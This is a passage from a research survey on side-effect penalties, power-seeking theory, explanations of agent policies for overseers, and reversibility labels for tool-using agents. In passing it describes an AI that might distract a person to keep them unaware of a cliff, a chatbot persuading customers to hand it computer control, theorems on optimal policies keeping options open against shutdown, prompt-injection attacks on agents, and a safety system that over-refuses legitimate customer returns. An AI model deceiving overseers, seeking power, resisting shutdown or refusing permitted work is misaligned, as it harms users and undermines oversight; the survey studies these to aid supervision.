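| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
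| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty, which counts every cell that differs from the start, led to fewer side effects than the attainable-utility penalty in the second and fourth tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the third task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. An agent with the attainable-utility penalty could push crates around with little penalty because it could push them back.

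Turner and colleagues prove a bound that explains this. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, each attainable utility differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this bound is 1 for one step and about 6.5 for ten, while the largest possible difference is 10.

These results come from agents playing the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels, though they stayed below PPO's. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, which surprised the researchers and contradicts the idea that more goals give better coverage. With a large enough final weight, the agent stopped moving.

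### Is impact a change in the world?

Alexander Turner has argued that only one of the two measures starts from the right idea, though they look like variations on one formula. He makes the argument in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, posted under his forum name (TurnTrout, 2019). Turner thinks an event has a large impact on an agent if it changes how well that agent can get what it wants, whereas the usual assumption is that impact depends on how much the event changes the world.

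The size of a change doesn't determine its importance. Rearranging stars that no one can ever reach would move an enormous amount of matter but be important to nobody, while losing your keys barely changes the world but can ruin your day.

Turner also considers ontology, the kinds of things a person takes the world to consist of. Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel exactly as important to someone with no idea what anything is made of as to someone who knows about atoms. If impact depended on a detailed description of the world, changing that description should change how important the bonus feels.

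Turner draws on a personal experience to argue against the idea that the feeling of impact depends on some fixed description that learning physics doesn't change. The experience was an ontological crisis, a period of doubt about whether anything valuable can exist in a world of particles. During it, Turner became unsure what was a big deal, and the uncertainty ended when the crisis did. If impact depended on a fixed description, the crisis should have made no difference. Turner's explanation is that a person who doubts whether anything has value can't tell whether an event makes valuable things harder to get.

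Impact could also mean a change in our ability to reach states, weighted by how much we care about them. Turner argues that this is a roundabout version of attainable utility, because we want access to states only for what they offer us. An event must make some physical difference to matter, but a physical difference alone isn't enough.

The strongest support in the comments comes from Kaj_Sotala, who suggests that people form concepts by grouping situations according to how they can get what they need from them. Money fifty steps to the left and money fifty steps to the right are both "within reach", while money on the Moon and money at Alpha Centauri are both "unreachable". Moving money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri therefore has no impact. This is a state abstraction based on a person's own needs instead of the reward.

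Other readers doubted that the idea helps anyone build a safe agent. Riceissa pointed out that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to measure impact on people in this sense, and that it is unclear what the measure adds once the AI has that understanding. Matthew Barnett replied that a penalty built from slightly wrong goals might still work, even though optimizing a slightly wrong goal might be catastrophic. The random rewards in the grids are some evidence for Barnett's view, but the hospital robot shows how a small omission can decide the outcome. Turner replied that the post describes why people find things important and doesn't yet specify what to build.

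Johnswentworth asked whether an agent should preserve what people can actually attain or what they believe they can attain. Preserving beliefs would reward deception, but what people can actually attain is hard to define when they care about things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. TurnTrout agreed this was a problem and gave another example. A person driving towards a cliff would lower their estimate of what they can attain if they noticed it, so a clever AI might distract them to keep that estimate high. He also conceded that the formal definitions aren't good enough to serve as an explicit objective.

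Two more critics of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* defended world states. Jollybard argued that concepts such as "vase" survive a change of ontology because people translate them into the new terms, and Turner answered that this was a large part of the post's point. Ricardo Meneghin argued that a useful agent gives weight to what matters for its goals instead of representing the world atom by atom, so its representation will register changes to humans if they matter to its plans. That works for people who stand in the agent's way, but the sleeping patient doesn't stand in the hospital robot's way, so the robot's reward-based groups leave out the fright.

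### Details that nobody cares about

Krakovna mainly worries that irrelevant details will dominate both kinds of measure outside toy worlds. A random goal in the real world is mostly a preference about things like the positions of air molecules. Almost any action changes those, so a careful action and a disastrous one could get nearly the same penalty. Naiff and Goel describe a related case from earlier work, in which an AI notices that its actions have nudged the Earth slightly and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

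Even auxiliary rewards that the robot's actions never change can do harm, because they raise the scale. Suppose the hospital designer adds eight of them, each worth 10 from S. The scale rises from 20 to 100, the ward's share of it falls from 1/20 to 1/100, and the robot now goes outside only if λ exceeds 10 instead of 2.

Krakovna suggests that coarser perception may help. If an agent can't perceive air molecules, all their arrangements look the same to it, as they do to people. The SafeLife results fit this fairly well. An auxiliary reward from the compressed image usually worked better than one from a random mixture of pixels, and compressing the image to one number usually worked better than compressing it to 4, 16 or 64.

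But people can't perceive some things that matter a great deal. Krakovna's own example is poisonous gas in a room, which an agent limited to human perception would miss. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced agent may benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and then the designer no longer controls how coarse they are. In their example of features that are too coarse, an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, whatever the waste is, so it may choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen.

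Krakovna concludes that a useful measure may have to assume something about what people value. She doesn't think this rules out the approach, because choosing a broad set of goals that people care about should still be easier than teaching an AI human values in full. Turner defends the method by arguing that its real-world version scores sequences of actions and observations, not arrangements of matter. Turner also argues that the method doesn't need goals that resemble human ones, because a large gain or loss of power affects nearly every goal.

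### Power, and how many states there are

That defence depends on a general notion of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average attainable utility from it, over many possible rewards:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present moment, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a one-step reward.

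Suppose each hospital state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. T has a power of 0.5, because the robot can only receive T's reward. From K the robot can stay or move to T, so it gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. H also has a power of 2/3, since it offers the same two destinations. W has 0.65, because the robot must first spend a step in K. This measure also shows no loss of power when the robot frightens the patient.

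Averages depend on which rewards the designer considers likely. If only T could give any reward, T would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore rely on symmetry for their main results. The robot can only stay in T once it is there, while from K it can either stay in K or reach other futures. For any reward function that favours T, swapping the rewards of K and T gives one that favours K at least as much. Counted this way, most reward functions give K at least as much power as T. Turner and colleagues prove that similar symmetries make it optimal to keep options open for most reward functions, and that these symmetries occur in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. The theorems concern optimal policies, not the ones that agents learn.

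Counting rewards over states requires a fixed list of states, and critics objected that any such list is arbitrary, since one state could be redescribed as a million. In the hospital example, staying at K is best for half of the random rewards and trampling the garden is best for the other half. Suppose we instead describe the trampled garden as a million states, one for each pattern of broken stems, and the robot can choose the pattern. The best of the million almost always has a higher reward than K, so staying is best for only about one reward in a million, and the argument for keeping the garden becomes an argument for destroying it.

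Turner answered that nobody is free to redescribe the world like this. The agent's architecture determines what it can observe and do, the task and its surroundings determine what those actions lead to, and together these give the model. In the hospital, the result depends on whether the robot can tell the patterns apart and steer towards the one it wants. If chance picks the pattern, a million random rewards average about 0.5, and staying is again best for about half of all rewards.

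One critic proposed a harder case, a sales chatbot whose only action is to send text. If a state is the whole conversation so far, no two conversations lead to the same state and the bot never runs out of things to write, so every state has equal power. The critic thought the result would change if states recorded every atom in the world, because the bot might talk its customer into giving it control of other computers. Turner replied that the extra detail makes no difference as long as nothing in the world can expand or limit what the bot can write. If people can shut the bot down, a correct model has to include that, and this changes the power of its states.

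Another critic accepted that an architecture determines the states, but said that the subjective step is choosing the architecture, where designers trade simplicity against performance. Turner didn't claim that only one architecture is right. Turner's answer holds for an agent that someone has already built, and an overseer can in principle check which states that agent distinguishes. But the overseer is still limited by the designer's choice. For example, no auxiliary reward over the hospital robot's five states can depend on whether a patient woke an hour ago.

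## Do grouped states help people understand and predict an agent?

An overseer who can list the states an agent distinguishes still has to understand the list. That should be easier if people already group situations by what follows from them. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, but mostly by having them navigate rather than watch an agent.

### How people learn a layout they never see

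In *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, Wientjes and Holroyd (2024) used an online game set in a museum. They recruited 141 people and excluded 21 under rules fixed in advance, leaving 120 for analysis. Each player was a guide who had to find the painting a visitor asked for. The museum had three wings of five rooms, with one painting in each room. Many hallways connected the rooms within a wing, but only one hallway joined each pair of wings. Players never saw a map, and nobody told them about the wings.

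Players moved by pressing one of two keys. Each key led to one of two rooms at random, so players couldn't choose exactly which room they entered next. But each key could take a player out of a wing in only one direction around the museum. The next painting was always in a different wing, so a player who knew only the wings could keep pressing the key that led towards that painting's wing.

This rule explained players' choices better than either a model with exact knowledge of every room or a model that calculated values from a successor representation. In one room for each wing and goal, the other key was the better choice. Players still followed the rule there most of the time, but slightly less often than in a comparable room where the rule was right, so they evidently knew some of the finer detail.

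The successor representation better explained how long players took to choose. When players crossed from one wing to another and the painting was in neither, their next choice took about 35 milliseconds longer than it did after a move within a wing. A successor representation predicts this delay because someone walking around a wing keeps entering the same five rooms and comes to expect them, so a room in another wing is a surprise.

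Players whose response times reflected the wings more strongly also earned larger bonuses and were better at recreating the layout of the paintings on a grid afterwards. These links come from exploratory analyses, and the response-time measures accounted for only 17.5% of the variation in bonuses. In an analysis planned in advance, players whose response times fitted the successor representation better did not earn more.

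People also learn this kind of structure when they have no destination to reach. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) reanalysed data from a task in which people saw 1,500 cues in a row and responded to each as fast as they could by pressing one or two keys. A random walk on a network set the order of the cues. The data covered 173 people on a network with three clusters, 185 on a regular lattice and 177 on random networks, and many people did the task on more than one type of network.

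A simpler model, which tracked only how often each cue had appeared recently, explained people's reaction times better than the successor representation on all three kinds of network. Combining the two models explained them best, so people also seem to have learned which cues tend to follow which. On the clustered network, they responded about 3% faster to the second cue in a new cluster than to the first, even after allowing for recency. Kahn and colleagues estimate that people's expectations reached about four to nine steps ahead.

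They also looked at how people form these expectations. People might update what they expect from a state using what they already expect from the next one. Or they might keep a fading trace of recent states and update their expectations for all of them whenever something new appears. The reaction times mainly supported the trace method. People who had seen a cue S, then another cue, then T responded about 30 milliseconds faster when T later came directly after S. The test for the other method found no clear effect, but far fewer sequences were suitable for it.

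In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported that people adapt less well to changes in the transitions between states than to changes in rewards. A successor representation would explain this, because it stays valid when only the rewards change but not when the transitions do.

Suppose a hospital porter has learned that the robot ends up in K, with nothing harmed, whenever it leaves S by the outside route. Builders then put up a fence, so the path from W now runs through the garden to T. A porter who sees the robot go from W to T will correct what they expect from W. But if they learn as a successor representation does, they will keep expecting a harmless delivery from S until they watch the whole trip or think it through.

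This example goes beyond the evidence, because none of these experiments put anyone in an overseer's position. The museum players chose their own routes, and the people in the reaction-time task only responded to cues. Neither group had to predict what another agent would do or notice when it did harm. The museum's wings were also useful partly because Wientjes and Holroyd had designed the keys to fit them. The results make it plausible that groups based on likely futures would feel natural to an overseer. They also suggest a drawback, since players kept using the rule about wings in rooms where it was wrong.

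### Abstract policy graphs

A graph can show people an agent's groups of states. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 34 works that explain an agent through a simpler stand-in for its policy. Seventeen of them use decision trees and nine use graphs. One of the nine, *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019), introduced the abstract policy graph. In this graph, each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

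The method needs a trained policy, the value of each state under that policy, a record of past moves, and a list of yes-or-no features that describe each state. It builds the graph as follows:

1. It discards recorded moves that the current policy would not make.
2. It groups the remaining states by the action the policy takes in them.
3. Within each group, it calculates how important each feature is.
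4. It splits a group on the most important feature, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.
5. It counts the recorded moves between groups to get the probabilities on the arrows.

For a feature that is true in a share p of a group's states, the importance is

|average value where the feature is true − average value where it is false| × √(p(1 − p))

For example, a hospital robot might take g in every state, with one recorded move from each. S and W then have a value of 1, and the other states have a value of 0. The features are "delivered", "outside", "garden trampled" and "patient frightened". Because the robot takes the same action in every state, all five states start in one group. "Delivered" has an importance of 0.49, "outside" 0.3, and the two harms 0.2 each, so the method splits the group on "delivered". Within each new group, all the values are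 equal, so the importance of every other feature drops to 0 and the splitting stops.

The finished graph has two nodes. With the medicine on board, the robot takes g and moves to "delivered", where it takes g again and stays. The graph is correct but shows neither harm. The harms had some importance at first only because they never occur before a delivery.

A supervisor can use such a graph to find out why the agent acts as it does in some state, by looking up the features that define the state's group. The state would move to another group if any of those features changed, but not otherwise. The supervisor can also follow the arrows to see what the agent is likely to do next and whether it might get stuck in a loop, and can check whether its behaviour depends on something it shouldn't. In one of Topin and Veloso's examples, an agent makes a product out of parts, and one node covers every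 state in which it holds parts 2 and 3. The agent always makes the final product in those states, and a supervisor can check this against the recipe.

The same kind of check works in the hospital. If a supervisor asks whether the state of the garden affects what the robot does, the two-node graph shows that it doesn't. This is a useful warning, but the supervisor gets it only if they think to ask and someone has recorded the state of the garden.

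Topin and Veloso tested the method on simulated production tasks with 32,768 states. Using moves recorded from a tenth of the states, it correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. When each action had only one possible outcome, the graph also predicted the agent's later actions consistently well. When outcomes involved chance, its predictions got steadily worse the further ahead they went, because each arrow is an average over a group of states that can behave differently. The graphs stayed small even when the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion. No people took part in these tests, so they don't show whether people can use the graphs.

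### Summaries by subgoal

Even a compact graph can be too much to read. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) builds one for three search-and-rescue robots that had to rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire. The graph recorded only whether each robot had detected or completed each task, but it still had 63 states and 577 transitions.

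They therefore kept only the most probable path through the graph, and only the moments on it when a robot completed a task. The resulting small chart of subgoals shows a flying robot and a ground robot rescuing the victim together, then two ground robots clearing the obstacle, and finally the flying robot putting out the fire.

To test the charts, Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 people through university mailing lists, 76 of them aged 18 to 24. Each person answered two questions using charts and two using animations of the most probable path. A typical question asked which robots were needed to clear the obstacle. On average, people got 1.8 out of 2 right with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. Both formats showed the same kind of path, so leaving out the steps between subgoals seems to have helped. Participants also rated the two formats on seven qualities, including trust and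 satisfaction, and the charts scored significantly higher only on completeness.

The same people also read short answers to questions such as "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?" An existing method for single agents, adapted to teams, gave an answer that included the irrelevant fire and obstacle but didn't explain that the rescue needs a ground robot's help. The new method first used knowledge of the mission to pick out the relevant robots and features. It raised scores from 2.3 to 5.2 out of 6, and people rated its answers higher on all seven qualities.

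Filtering worked because the questions were about the tasks the researchers had chosen to keep. If the mission had included a flower bed and nobody had listed "flower bed intact" as a feature, the flower bed could not have appeared in the chart or the answers. The chart also leaves out anything off the most probable path. If a hospital robot went around the outside on 60% of its trips and through the ward on the other 40%, its chart would show only the harmless trips around the outside.

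In the 2022 work, one policy controlled the whole team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers robots that each follow their own policy and see only their immediate surroundings. Such a team has no shared clock, so the order of two tasks may be unknown. The method produces a diagram of the tasks in which an arrow means that one task came before another. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, either could have come first.

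The comparison was with abstract policy graphs, one per robot, shown side by side with each robot's most likely sequence highlighted. These highlights can mislead readers about what the robots do together. Suppose two robots each start with job A or job B. On 40% of missions the first robot starts with A and the second with B, on 40% they do the reverse, and on 20% both start with A. Each robot's graph correctly shows A as its most likely first job, at 60%. A reader who combines the two graphs would expect both robots to start with A, which is the least common of the three patterns.

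Twenty people with an average age of about 23 tried both kinds of summary. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new one and 3.1 with the graphs, and again rated the new one higher only on completeness. The researchers converted each diagram into a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules before showing it to participants, and showed the three most common plans with their frequencies. Some of the gain may therefore come from the layout.

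In a second study, 21 people read explanations that separated what must happen from what may happen. For example, task A must be complete before task C, and task B may need to be. For all three types of question, people answered more questions correctly with these explanations than with ones that listed only certain conditions. They also rated these explanations higher on every quality. The study used four robots and four tasks. In a simulated warehouse with 19 tasks, the method's answer to a "when" question contained no certain conditions and 153 possible ones, more than most people would want to read.

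### Text, video and snapshots

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) summarizes an agent's behavior in words. The researchers recorded 50 runs of an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. A simple program turned each observation and action into a sentence, and a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarized the agent's behavior from those sentences.

They compared these texts with an established method that picks out video highlights. After exclusions, 192 people recruited online took part. In the first task, each person watched two minutes of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on every quality, and 75.5% of people preferred it. In the second task, people saw one kind of summary and had to decide which of three short videos showed the agent it described. They did this once for an efficient agent, once for an agent that could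 see only nearby squares, and once for an agent that moved at random. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary for any of the three agents, but for the agent that could see only nearby squares, people who read the text were significantly more confident than people who watched highlights.

The participants' comments help explain the preference: several liked not having to interpret the videos themselves. One had noticed the agent turning at odd moments and wrote of the text, "The summary explains why." But the language model was given only descriptions of what the agent did, so any reason it gave was inferred from behaviour. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries point by point and confirmed 82% of the content, counting partial agreement as half. All the students who reviewed one of the agents rejected the claim that it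 frequently checked for walls. An overseer who finds a text easy to follow may not check the videos for errors like this.

Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, used pictures instead. A neural network compressed each frame of an Atari game, and a clustering method grouped frames that looked alike and came close together in time. The display showed one picture for each group, joined in order, so that a viewer could see a whole game at a glance. Nine people with backgrounds in computer science but no expertise in reinforcement learning had to match an animation of an agent to one of six recorded games. They did this for five Atari titles, once with the grouped pictures and once with full animations.

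Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the two displays. Takagi and colleagues take the similar accuracy as a sign that the groups preserved what mattered, but nine people are too few to show this. Even if all nine had been right with one display and only five with the other, the difference would not have been significant in the test they used.

Most participants found the grouped pictures useful, especially a strip that showed them in order from left to right. But one wrote that, with so many frames missing, you had to "make a mental leap" to see how a cluster could stand for the state of the game. The network had grouped frames by appearance, while this participant was looking for what was happening in the game. In a hospital, the same method might group pictures of the robot beside a sleeping patient with pictures of it beside a frightened one, because they could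 look almost identical.

### How viewers fill the gaps

Any summary leaves out most situations, so viewers have to work out what the agent would do in the rest. Two people can make different predictions from the same example. One who learns that the hospital robot crosses the garden from S might expect it to do the same in any similar situation. Another might conclude that it takes the quickest route, and expect it to cut through the ward if the garden gate is locked.

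Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied these two habits in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They wrote one program that predicts an agent's action by copying what it did in similar states, and another that first infers the agent's goals. For each program, they selected examples that would help it predict the agent well. In simulations, a program usually predicted much better from the examples chosen for it than from those chosen for the other program. On the test questions for a grid world, the program that infers goals predicted every action from its own examples, but only 22% from the copying program's examples.

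The researchers then gave the examples to 147 people, who each predicted nine further actions. Among those who saw an agent choosing drugs for a disguised version of HIV treatment, 78% described copying from similar cases, and only one person described inferring a goal. People who saw the examples chosen for copying got 45% right, and those who saw the other examples got 33%. Guessing would have given 25%.

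In the grid world, where an agent moved between coloured tiles, the choice of examples made no difference. People got 38% right with one set and 37% with the other. More of them described inferring goals than copying, though over half the descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring goals got 66% right and those who described copying got 27%, but people chose their own approach, so those who inferred goals may have understood the task better to begin with.

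So matching a summary to the viewer's way of generalizing helped in one task out of two. In the grid world, Lage and colleagues had told people that the agent responded only to the colours of tiles, but some people's comments showed that they still thought it was heading for the centre of the screen. They were grouping situations by position, while the agent grouped them by colour. This suggests that a summary can match the agent's groups perfectly and still mislead someone who groups situations differently.

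### Liking an explanation and predicting the agent

In several of these studies, ratings and the number of correct answers didn't rise or fall together. The table covers only the comparisons with human participants, and "no" means no significant difference.

| Study | How it grouped or selected situations | More correct answers? | Higher ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022: charts against animations | By tasks detected or completed | Yes | Only for completeness |
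| Boggess and colleagues, 2022: filtered answers | By tasks detected or completed | Yes | Yes |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2026: ordering rules against graphs | By tasks completed and their order | Yes | Only for completeness |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2026: "must" and "may" explanations | By tasks completed and their order | Yes | Yes |
| Admoni and colleagues: text against video | By patterns a language model described | No | Yes |
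| Takagi and colleagues: grouped pictures against animations | By appearance and time | No | No difference in confidence |
| Lage and colleagues: matched examples | Selected examples, no groups | In one task of two | Not measured |

If an organization chose between explanations by asking its staff which they preferred, it would probably pick the text over the video highlights, despite having no evidence that the text helped people recognize the agent. It might also see little reason to replace the animations with charts, although people answered twice as many questions correctly with the charts.

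None of these studies grouped states by a bisimulation metric, a successor representation, the starting sets of options or attainable utilities. The ordering rules come closest to reachability, because they show which tasks have to come before others. The museum experiment tested a successor representation, but as a model of the players' own expectations. The evidence that reachability-based groups would help an overseer is therefore indirect. People seem to form such groups themselves, and they answer questions better when given a short summary built on other kinds of groups.

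The samples and tasks also limit how far the results apply to professional overseers. The participants in the team studies came from university mailing lists, and three of the seven comparisons in the table involved 21 people or fewer. All the agents worked in grid worlds, video games or a simulated clinic, and people studied them for only minutes.

Most of the questions also asked about things the explanation covered. People often had the explanation in front of them and had to apply it to a new map, which tests whether it is clear and relevant. None of the studies tested whether people noticed a harm that the summary left out. In studies like these, an overseer with a chart of the hospital robot's subgoals could get full marks for predicting when the medicine arrives without answering any questions about the patient.

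## Does sorting actions by whether they can be undone help supervise deployed agents?

Many agents now in use are language models that call tools, small programs that read a file, send an email or charge a card. Their supervisors rarely have a chart of the agent's states, but they often have a label on each action showing whether anyone can undo it. This label is the simplest abstraction based on reachability. It records only whether the state just before the action can still be reached, while relative reachability counts all the states that the action puts out of reach.

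Such labels already help decide when an agent has to ask a person. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared interface that lets providers label their tools as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or open-world (in contact with outside systems). The software that runs the agent may let it use a read-only tool without asking but show a confirmation dialog before it uses a destructive one. According to the protocol's blog, this is the most common use of the labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

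Providers fill in the hints themselves, so hints can be missing or wrong. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry and found that 26% had no hints. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on all of them. Without that publisher, the share with no hints was 47%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports a share of 58.8% in a random sample. Under the protocol, software should assume the worst case when hints are missing, but not all software follows that rule strictly. A dishonest provider can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

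### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these judgments from each call's context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data themselves, so they checked the method against internal data where they could. They couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, such as trades in a test. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could change as agents take on other work.

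Claude judged each call separately because Anthropic has no reliable way to link its customers' calls into sessions. A low rate per call can still mean a high rate per task. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. Real calls aren't independent, so this is only an illustration.

Checking calls one at a time also misses harm that comes from several calls together. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another example, an agent reserves a room, sends invitations that name it, and then cancels the reservation because its plan has changed. The reservation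 was easy to undo, but the guests now have the wrong address.

### Five classes instead of two

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replace the two-way label with five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
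| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost and an acceptable result | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

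The study's registry assigns a class to each of 536 tools from 20 providers' servers, with 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. The protocol's hints were translated into the same classes for the 481 tools where the hints could be verified. The two sets of labels differed for 118 tools, with the hints stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry had hints marking them as read-only, so software that relied on the hints could run them without asking anyone.

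The registry's labels are drafts, written with help from AI. Sufi rated a sample of 150 tools to check them and left two undecided. The ratings matched the registry for 75 of the other 148, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Sufi is one of the registry's authors and approved most of the ratings in batches suggested by an AI, so this is not an independent test, but it still shows where the ratings differ. Sufi agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but on only one of 31 in R1, the class that lets an agent change something without asking first. The disagreements partly reflect different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

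A wrong label can directly cause harm. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's irreversible actions until they are safe to release. With correct labels, the system let no irreversible effects through by mistake in 200 trials. With deliberately wrong labels, it let 17 through.

### When undoing an action destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether actions that look restorable really are. In one test, an agent edited a paragraph of a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly, which erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

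Databases have the same problem. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure then dropped the table, deleting the new row. A comparison with the database's state before the agent acted would have found nothing wrong, because the two states matched. In Git, a system that tracks versions of software, an undo command removed a contributor's later work from the branch and left the agent's change in place.

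These procedures use the starting state as their baseline, so they count the colleague's work as part of the damage. The merge comes closer to using the inaction baseline from side-effect penalties.

Recovery can also depend on details that aren't in a tool's name. When an agent closed a browser tab with unsaved text, reopening it recovered the text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text from a rich editor was lost in all three. A single label for "close tab" is therefore wrong in some settings. The researchers chose these tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general use.

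### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

Deleting a message restores the channel, but the people who read the message still know what it said and may have acted on it. Their knowledge is part of the state of the world, and no tool can erase it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who responds to an agent's offer before the agent withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the supplier's response, so the only protection is to control who sees the offer and when.

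For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) also classifies sending an email as destructive, even though this only adds a message to the mailbox.

Notifications are harder to classify. When a change also triggers a notification, Waghmare and Sufi classify only the change. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even if every attendee gets an email about it. The researchers accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

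### Finer labels and the number of approval requests

Finer labels might reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of agents, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their system requires approval before any action in R2 or above. Once an agent has read some data, the system also treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared this system with requiring approval before every change.

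The five-class system's finer labels didn't reduce the number of approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the system would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for the simple rule. Of the 770 runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have needed no approval under the five-class system and 118 under the simple rule.

The five-class system would have asked a person before more of the successful attacks than the simple rule, but only because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak. In 29 recorded runs, an attacker achieved their goal through planted instructions and the researchers could identify the action involved. The five-class system would have asked before that action in all 29 runs, and the simple rule in 18. When the researchers counted fetching a web page as ordinary reading, the five-class system's total also fell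 to 18. Because these are recordings, they can't show whether a person would have refused the request.

People also become less willing to approve each step. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic describes this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Interrupting the agent can limit the damage from a bad edit, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. Labeling actions by reversibility could help these users pick out the few that should still need approval in advance.

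### Searching for a way back

A fixed label doesn't show how someone would undo an action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a system that searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed one. The search relies on a hand-written list that puts each tool that changes something into one of five tiers:

- Another tool reverses it exactly.
- Its effect is reversible only under a stated condition.
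- Another tool compensates for it at some loss.
- It permanently uses something up.
- It affects the outside world.

Tools in the last two tiers score 0. An exact inverse scores w, which is the list author's confidence in the entry. A conditional inverse also scores w if its condition holds. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss). For example, if the confidence is 0.9 and a cancellation fee makes the loss 0.1, the score is 0.81. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses any call that scores below 0.80.

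The system was tested with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on the shop tasks, where the system often refused returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

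The search may have contributed little. In a separate comparison with one model on the airline tasks, a version with no usable inverses, which refused almost every change, gained 0.087 points, while the full version gained 0.080. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit beyond that of refusing more often. An overseer can still learn from each refusal, because the system identifies the step that can't be undone.

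Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by what it costs if a user changes their mind halfway through a task. The cost depends on which class of action conflicts with the new instruction:

- **Idempotent:** the action changed nothing, so there is no cost.
- **Reversible:** the agent has to carry out the exact inverse, which is usually cheap.
- **Compensable:** the agent can't avoid some cost, such as a cancellation fee.
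- **Irreversible:** the agent can no longer fully satisfy the new instruction.

A better planner can't make recovery easier once the agent has acted. A designer can, by adding tools that cancel actions or compensate for them, or by making the agent leave irreversible steps until late in the task. The name "idempotent" for the first class can mislead, because in the protocol's hints it means only that repeating an action has no further effect. Deleting a file, for example, can be both idempotent and irreversible.

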